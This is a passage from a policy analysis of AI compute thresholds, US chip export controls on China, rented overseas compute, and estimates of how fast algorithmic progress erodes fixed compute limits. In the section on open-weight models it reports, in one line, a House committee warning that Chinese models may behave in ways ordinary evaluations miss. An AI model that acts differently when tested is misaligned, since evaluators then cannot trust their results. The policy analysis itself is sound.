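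Gupta and Reddie argue that US officials could easily reverse export controls on AI because nobody had defined the harm that the rules were supposed to prevent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers. The change of administration could also explain these reversals, since new administrations often change policy even when the old rules were well defined.

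The military examples weaken the case for compute thresholds less than Gupta and Reddie suggest, at least in the dispute over release gates. An army does not normally publish its targeting models, so a test before release would miss them too. The objection is stronger for small specialised models that are public, particularly in biology. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover those with a 10^23 FLOP threshold, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers, and data quality matters more to what the tools can do.

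Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give the main reply to this kind of criticism. Despite the defects they list, they expect new frontier capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. They think a threshold can still be useful if it identifies which models deserve scrutiny, even though it can't predict what those models will be able to do. A regulator who wants early warning of a new danger would sensibly start with the largest training runs.

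For open-weight models, the reply covers only part of the problem. A threshold will probably flag the first model to show a dangerous capability, but it may miss the cheaper open models that follow. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities adds to the problem, because the Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time. A model that counted as frontier in 2025 could be ordinary by 2028, and its developer could then argue that it no longer poses systemic risk, even if it could help somebody make a weapon as well as before.

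Gupta and Reddie propose that regulators start from harm instead. Independent evaluators would test whether systems can perform specific dangerous tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or finding and exploiting a software flaw, and would record what hardware each system needed. If a group of mid-range chips turned out to be enough for one of these tasks, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds immediately. Regulators would still use a FLOP threshold, but test results would determine where it is set. Gupta and Reddie concede that compute still matters, that developers can train models to do well on known benchmarks, and that whoever runs the tests gains a good deal of power.

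## Have chip export controls limited who can train near-frontier models?

Unlike the FLOP thresholds in EU and US state law, export controls on chips can stop a large training run, because a developer without enough chips cannot train the model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have kept releasing near-frontier models. 80,000 Hours, which advises on careers and global problems, estimates that their best models are about six months behind the best American ones.

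The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. Their effect on who can train a strong model is less clear, because for most of this period Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The US government did not try to stop this until November 2026.

### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Companies need a BIS licence to send chips above a certain performance to certain countries or customers. The requirement still applies when the chips change hands abroad. It also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Nearly every change since 2022 has altered which chips need a licence, which buyers need one, or how readily BIS grants licences.

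The US issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls it the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. One of them, the H800, calculates about as fast as the H100 in AI training but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3.

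A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought such chips under the licence requirement. The rule also covered more countries, including some in the Middle East, and companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the abandoned framework that Gupta and Reddie point to, would have gone much further. It sorted countries into tiers and required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce it. The administration did not issue a replacement until November 2026. Reuters reports that in the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

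### Licensed sales to China

President Trump reopened direct sales to China in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its more advanced chips but not its best. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the agency's policy on license applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

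Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports these figures from data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The chips were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These four companies, which account for about 31% of the approved chips, are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

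By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped them. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government had told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect China's own chip industry. So the licences probably added little to China's computing power, and Chinese policy accounts for some of the remaining shortage.

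The approvals matter more as evidence of how firmly the US government holds to its own controls. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100. If all the approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched the computing power of about 879,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total AI computing power at about 4.6 million H100s, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report in the Russian trade outlet ServerNews. On that estimate, the US government had agreed within six months to sales equal to nearly a fifth of China's total.

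### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Chinese developers can train models on chips that they don't own and that are outside China. Tencent rents advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented computing power is in South-East Asia, mainly Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

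Renting computing power on chips abroad to Chinese companies was widely thought to be legal. The 2023 rule required a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that it did not expressly cover such rentals. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that a company selling computation as a service ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules.

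BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered chip rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier arrangements contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate rental. If a court found that BIS still lacks those powers, the new rule could lose its most important part.

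The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts the share at roughly a fifth. But rented chips usually sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, which makes them more useful for big training runs. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of China's computing power that can train the most advanced models. China also uses smuggled chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates supply about 22% of its AI computing power in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied roughly a third by the end of 2025.

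An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. ChinaTalk cites the analysis because Chinese companies have had no lawful way to buy those chips. This is one analyst's inference, but if it is right, several of China's best models depended on gaps in the controls.

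### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires companies to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

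The rule also applies to chips that suppliers delivered before it existed. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to such a customer, the owner or operator has to get a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one or face future export restrictions. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking.

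The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up somewhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

The rule still has two gaps. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. Anyone who relies on the exemption has to file with BIS and show that the chips do only commercial work. This is harder to show when the customer also builds advanced AI models, as Alibaba and ByteDance do. Second, the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

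### What 12 million TPP allows

The rule defines a "significant volume" as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), either at one data centre or across several that share work over a network, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is the unit that US export rules use to compare chips:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

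Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about the same either way.

An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. A TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, and ChinaTalk, which seems to use a slightly more exact speed, gives about 760.

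DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on its H800s. Since an H800 does this kind of arithmetic about as fast as an H100, 750 H100s would need

2,788,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,717 hours, or about 155 days.

DeepSeek trained V3 in a little under two months with 2,048 chips. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips under the limit, without a licence, to repeat the run in about five months. Five months is a minimum for the whole project, because it leaves out the experiments before the final training run. The estimate also depends on V3's design, which needed little training compute for a model of its size.

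The limit is much more severe for larger runs. At the same pace, 750 chips would need about 17 months to reach the EU's threshold, which is more than three times V3's total, and about 14 years to reach California's. In practice, the limit rules out a frontier training run on chips rented without a licence. Splitting the run across data centres that share the work over a network does not avoid the limit, because the rule counts their chips together.

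V3 was near the frontier when DeepSeek published it in December 2024, but it no longer is. The rule can therefore keep a Chinese developer from reaching the current frontier while still allowing it to train a model as capable as the best of two years ago. Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability in this way. If models of V3's size turned out to have a dangerous capability, the November rule would not stop anyone from training such a model on rented chips.

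The limit is also a cap on the number of chips in use at any one time, whereas a FLOP threshold counts total computation, so a developer can do more training on the same 750 chips by running them for longer. The limit applies only to chips rented abroad. In the first half of 2026, the Commerce Department permitted Tencent to buy 150,000 H200s or similar chips, about 200 times as many as the company could now rent in Malaysia without a licence.

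### Early effects and enforcement

Within a day, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, responded by giving up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase that it had announced four days earlier. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Damac supplies Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Some operators had already written clauses into their contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if US rules changed.

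ChinaTalk expects the rule to add about six months to the US lead in AI if the Commerce Department enforces it, which is uncertain. BIS's announcement says the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it. The Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers at embassies worldwide last year, including one in South-East Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

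Enforcement has visibly reduced Chinese server imports before. Imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia responded to US pressure by requiring permits to export AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

### How large the compute gap is

Chinese-made chips cannot yet replace American ones. The US and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. In December 2024 the US also restricted sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia sells worldwide, according to ServerNews.

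Estimates of the resulting gap vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. The oldest one below is from *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | US and Chinese shares of advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Rest of the world against China, end of 2025 (implied) | about 10 to 1 |
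| 80,000 Hours | US and Chinese AI computing power, 2026 | 16 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, if none reached China from abroad | 21–49 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power that each country produces | 50 to 1 |

The ratio of 10 to 1 is inferred from Epoch AI's estimate that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s is about a third of China's total and about 3% of the world's. That implies the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in China and 22 million worldwide, so the rest of the world had about 10 times as much as China. The rest of the world includes Europe, the Gulf and other regions as well as the US, so on these numbers the US advantage must have been smaller than 10 to 1 at the end of 2025. If the ratio is 16 to 1 in 2026, either the gap has grown very quickly or the two estimates use different methods.

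Estimates of China's total vary just as much. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million is well above two estimates in ChinaTalk. One analyst added up chip shipments, Chinese production and foreign cloud access and got 2.7 million. Another estimated how much computing Chinese AI services need and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges that this second method involved a good deal of guesswork. Every estimate still gives the United States several times as much computing power as China.

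The controls do not explain the whole five-to-one gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so they would buy fewer chips even without the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. At that price, the same budget buys about 62% as much, which would account for only a small part of the gap. But this comparison leaves out chips that companies cannot get at any price, and investment they might have attracted if they had been sure of their supply.

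Opponents of the controls argue that they only push China towards making its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell to China so that its developers keep using American technology, which also suits Nvidia's business. The Institute for Progress replies that the Chinese government will protect demand for domestic chips anyway, by telling companies and public bodies what to buy. The institute argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet that demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power and would not replace Chinese ones. China's decision to discourage purchases of the H200 fits the claim that the government will protect domestic demand, but it also suggests that a licence to sell may not lead to many sales.

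Chip export controls seem to have limited how much Chinese developers can do more than whether they can train near-frontier models. Researchers estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind the frontier, just outside the usual range for a near-frontier model. The actual lag is about half that, largely because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. But China's strongest models were often trained on clusters abroad, so the period before November 2026 is a poor test of what strictly enforced controls would do.

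### Whom the controls leave alone

The licence requirements depend on where a company has its headquarters and where the chips are going, not on what a model can do or whether its developer will publish the weights. OpenAI needed no export licence to train gpt-oss-120b in the United States, and export law did not require it to test the model before publishing it. A developer in France or Japan is in much the same position, since the general licence requirement for its country ended when the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

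According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that rule's control on model weights covered only certain advanced closed-weight models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing its weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed that control. The government can still act against a particular closed model, as it did with Fable 5, but its standing controls now cover chips and not weights.

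A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy and that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the same price. Its first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", calls for more American open-weight models. The committee chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to pay to remove. They are mainly concerned about dependence on China, but the report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

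### Competition and safety

BIS justifies the November rule on national security grounds, citing uses of AI it wants to prevent, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Most of these would also concern a safety evaluator. But BIS is concerned with what the Chinese government and companies might do with advanced AI, whereas the case for evaluating models before release rests on what anyone might do with a released model.

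The terms of the controls are mostly about competition. To sell H200s to China, a company must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The number shipped to China can be no more than half the number shipped to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. The plan also gave the US government a 25% fee. These terms protect American buyers and raise revenue, and they don't depend on whether the developer receiving the chips tests its models carefully. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also treats the controls as part of a contest over advanced AI.

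Some people who worry about AI safety support the controls as a way to gain time for safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so a larger lead would give them more time for it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports hearing the same argument repeatedly in Washington. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that in practice the answer is always a larger lead, in which case the extra time would never go to safety.

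Even if export controls preserved an American lead, the lead would only help if American developers used it to test their models, which the controls don't require. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and presents a middle path as more likely. If a government relied on the controls instead of requiring evaluation before release, trade talks could weaken its safety policy.

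## How fast does algorithmic progress lower the compute a capability needs?

Legal limits on training compute are fixed numbers, but training methods keep improving, so the compute needed for a dangerous capability can fall below them. How long compute controls remain effective depends on how quickly the compute needed falls, and published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60.

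### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. A method that reaches the same test score with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. These gains usually reflect better training data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress".

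The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and how well the model predicted the next word in standard texts. Their starting point was a known scaling law:

prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

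N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the error that remains at any scale, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as raising N and D by a constant percentage every year, and they estimated that percentage from their 231 models. On their preferred estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year, which other researchers round to 3.

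One weakness of the estimate is that it assumes the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date. Some developers have better methods than others at any given time, and those developers may also have more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate considerably in either direction. The estimate also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning training.

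Another approach is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their compute over time. Scher (2025), who is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across score levels was a 16-fold drop in compute per year. A weighted average that favored the levels Scher considered more informative was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold because only a few models determine each line.

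Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result rested on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting from such a model makes later progress look faster. When Scher left both out, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that the objection was wrong. Shah's other objections, that developers may tune recent models to do well on familiar benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use, are harder to check. Shah still agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for this kind of progress.

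Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a leading developer's existing results falls. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leader's outputs. A forecast of how far the leaders will get should therefore use a lower rate, but catch-up is the relevant rate for a limit meant to keep a known capability out of reach.

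| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× with later data |
| Ho and others, 2025, as listed by Epoch AI | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× |
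| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | about 60× | as above |

The ranges overlap so much that these studies don't rule out each other's central figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which is towards the lower end of the ranges.

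### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor r every year. After t years it takes C / r^t. It reaches a tenth of its original level when r^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln r

The same reasoning gives the time for any other reduction. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 750 H100s could perform in about five months. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today has to fall by a factor of about 33 to fit into a run of that size, which takes ln 33 / ln r years.

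| Yearly fall in compute needs (r) | Time until a tenth is enough | Time from 10^26 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |

On these figures, a Chinese developer could match the capabilities of a present-day 10^26 FLOP model within about one to three years, using only chips that the November 2026 rule lets it rent without a licence. That range depends mostly on which estimate is used.

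A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress, as Heim and Koessler expected. If the compute a capability needs falls sixfold a year, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^22 after three years to cover the same capabilities. That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose. The training compute of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B would exceed the lowered threshold more than thirtyfold. A threshold that low would still cover the dangerous models, but it would no longer distinguish them from hundreds of ordinary ones.

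Cheaper chips add to the problem when money limits a developer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 a year, or tenfold in 1.6 years. Cheaper chips don't affect limits on the number of operations or on chip performance.

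All of these rates come from benchmarks or next-word prediction. None of these studies measured how quickly compute requirements fall for a specific dangerous skill, such as planning the production of a pathogen. Those requirements could fall faster than average if a developer can train for that skill alone, or more slowly if the skill depends on rare knowledge that only a large model retains. Finding out would require testing successive models for that skill.

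### Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, which also benefits the developers who were already ahead. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer who still had $1,000 in 2021 could do much more with it.

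Their model combines two functions. If i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance p, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. Both shift the curve of performance against investment up and to the left. The leftward shift is called the access effect, and the upward shift is called the performance effect.

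Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP while a follower trains with 10^25. At the start, training a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon takes 10^26 FLOP, so only the leader can do it. After about 1.3 years, the follower can too. By then, the leader's 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 10^27 with the old methods. The leader still has ten times the follower's compute, but both developers can now train a model with the weapons capability. If the leader also spends more each year, as large developers have done, its lead grows, but the follower still gains the capability after 1.3 years.

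The model therefore supports Toner's point about fixed capabilities. A lead at the frontier does not keep a given capability scarce, because someone who wants to make a weapon only needs an AI model that is good enough for that task.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to others the critical period, which is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. To make use of this period, they want governments to require large developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results. Leading developers could also use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Like Scher and colleagues, Heim and Pilz doubt that defence would work as well in biology, and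 they support early intervention for capabilities of that kind, including tighter control of compute.

Open weights can end the critical period early, as soon as one developer able to train such a model publishes it, even if many others still can't afford to train their own. To prevent this, compute controls would have to keep every such developer below the required scale, while a release gate would have to stop only the one that wants to publish.

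### Improvements that only pay off at scale

The example assumes that better methods help the leader and the follower equally, which may be wrong. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even make them worse.

Sanderson and colleagues tested several innovations on small versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent ones, which stabilise training, encode word order and speed up part of the calculation, together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, brought no gain at that size, though developers of larger models use it widely. They estimate from published results that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a gain of 20 to 50 times over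 the designs it replaced.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's summary of a study, attributes perhaps 99% of historical algorithmic gains to compute-dependent innovations. It concludes that export controls would slow progress by making the most valuable improvements harder to find and check, but would not stop it. The evidence is thin, since the experiments used models of up to about 165 million parameters and measured next-word prediction.

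In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' rate implies over roughly a decade. They trained small transformers with and without improvements that researchers had made since 2017, and trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, with increasing amounts of compute.

The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, adds another scale-dependent factor of 3.7. All the other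 improvements Gundlach and colleagues count contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with little compute have gained far less from better algorithms than the headline figures. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about twentyfold, less than the gain from a decade of better hardware. They suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If they are right, a fixed limit stays effective for longer than the table's rates would predict. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.1 times a year, the compute needed for a capability takes about three years to fall tenfold.

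There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to present limits. First, the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Second, scale-dependent gains can begin well below present limits. The transformer's 352-fold advantage is an estimate for a training run nearly 800 times smaller than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that stays just under the threshold gets the full advantage. Reasoning training may be another innovation that would not have helped a model as small as GPT-2, but DeepSeek-R1 benefited from it at about a third of the EU's threshold. Scale-dependence would make present limits last longer only if the next important innovations start to help above those limits, and nobody knows whether they will.

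Better data may also explain some of what Gundlach and colleagues could not test. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency. That seems far too much for the differences in their design to explain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add a lot of text written by other models. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than innovations that need scale.

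### Whether compute limits slow the research

Compute limits would stay effective longer if they also slowed the research that reduces how much compute training needs. To test whether they would, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated the total operations and the hardware used for the paper that introduced each one.

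Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The transformer, introduced in 2017, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total and a single machine with eight chips, which together ran at about a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads a large model across many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

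Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each project had been capped at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so this is a very strict cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research. His result helps explain why the draft treaty from MIRI, where he works, restricts research as well as training runs.

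The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it omits failed attempts and the larger runs that later confirmed an idea. It also omits the unpublished innovations of closed developers, who have the most compute. On the other hand, researchers under a cap might have found some of the blocked half anyway by running smaller experiments. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so blocking half of them would not necessarily block half of the gains. The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most valuable innovation by far, is among those that needed little compute.

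A cap may have more effect in future. The number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, and the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year across the whole list. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That many chips is slightly more than a Chinese company can now rent abroad without a licence, and over 60 times the MIRI treaty's limit on unmonitored chips.

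Barnett found that researchers can develop an innovation with little compute, and Josephson found that the most valuable innovations need scale. These findings are compatible because an idea can come from a small experiment, but researchers must test it in a large model to learn whether it works there. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A compute cap on one group of developers makes this testing harder for them, but they can skip it when somebody with more compute publishes the result.

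### Can developers with little compute catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that developers with small training budgets can narrow the gap with leading ones. According to *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers compared a leading developer, whose training spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The leader soon pulls ahead, but each further increase in compute improves the model less than the one before, so the gap eventually narrows even though the leader's spending keeps growing.

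In a simplified model, the part of prediction error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is compute adjusted for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent close to this. If methods double in efficiency every eight months and chips every two years, the meek developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year on a fixed budget. The leader's grows about fourteenfold because it also spends more each year. The gap between their errors, as a share of the starting error, peaks at about 24% after five years, then falls to 18% after ten and 11% after fifteen. By the tenth year the leader is spending over 350,000 times as much as the meek developer.

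The brief acknowledges several weaknesses. A small difference in prediction error can matter a lot when models compete directly, as in games or, presumably, cyberattack and defence. The argument may fail for models that learn by trial and error or from synthetic data, which may acquire skills that are not in human text. It also assumes that the meek developer gets the full benefit of better methods, which conflicts with the finding about scale that the same three researchers later published with others. If the argument holds, restricting chips will eventually stop working even against developers with very small budgets. The MIT researchers suggest that governments may then have to regulate data, algorithms and research.

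Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the next few years. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. A better method makes up for such a gap in spending only if it helps the developer that spends less more than it helps the other.

New ideas don't seem to favour developers with less compute. Scarcity may push a developer like DeepSeek to find ways of saving compute, but AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and richer companies can run more of them. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

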